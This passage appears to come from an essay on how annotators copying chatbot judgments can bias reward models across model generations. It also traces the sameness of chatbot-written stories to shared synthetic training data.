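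But the 10 percent figure is no reason to worry less about preferences. In the earlier example, 70 percent of people prefer B, but the reward model favours A because annotators copy 35 percent of the labels from a chatbot that always picks A. If a developer uses that reward model to train the next chatbot, that chatbot will also pick A, and if annotators copy it at the same rate, the next reward model will favour A just as much. The error can persist across generations even though people choose 65 percent of the labels themselves.

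With a copying share of 25 percent, B would keep a narrow majority of 52.5 percent. The next chatbot would therefore pick B, ending the mistake after one generation. Its copied labels would then raise B's share to 77.5 percent, which overstates how much people like B. This simple model assumes that each chatbot fully adopts the reward model's verdict and learns nothing about the question from any other source. A real chatbot might find the repealed statute in a legal database, but there is no such database for matters of taste, so a copied preference could last longer.

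Standard advice about collapse also assumes that developers know where their data came from. A researcher quoted in Science News' *Here’s why turning to AI to train future AIs* recommends keeping track of all data and not training new models only on AI-generated material. The article adds that companies check heavily for drift in their data and would notice problems early. They would surely notice if a model began writing gibberish. But to notice that it now ranks A above B, they would need to know what people prefer, and undisclosed copying distorts that information.

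### Drift towards models' tastes

Models can become more alike without a collapse in quality. DSHR's Blog quotes Samantha Cole's report on a 2026 study by Sil Hamilton and David Mimno of Cornell University, who collected 20,000 stories from four chatbots using five prompts. The same 11 words, including the names Elias and Mara and the occupations of lighthouse keeper and clockmaker, appeared in more than 88 percent of the stories. The chatbots differed little from one another.

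Cox cites Cole's report as a sign of model collapse, but the researchers attribute the repetition partly to the training that makes models safe and well behaved. Hamilton also told Cole that developers generate much of their training data with other companies' models, so most models are related. One source is WildChat, a public collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT, of which 166 contain the name Elias. Models trained on it copied the style, and developers then used those models to produce newer datasets.

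Annotators who delegate their judgments to a chatbot could add to this drift by approving that chatbot's style, as the experiments on preference leakage suggest. But shared synthetic data and ordinary reward-model bias would push models in the same direction even if every annotator were honest. To find out how much delegation contributes, a developer could train two reward models on the same pairs, one with labels from supervised annotators and one with labels from the usual workforce, and compare the answers each scores highly.
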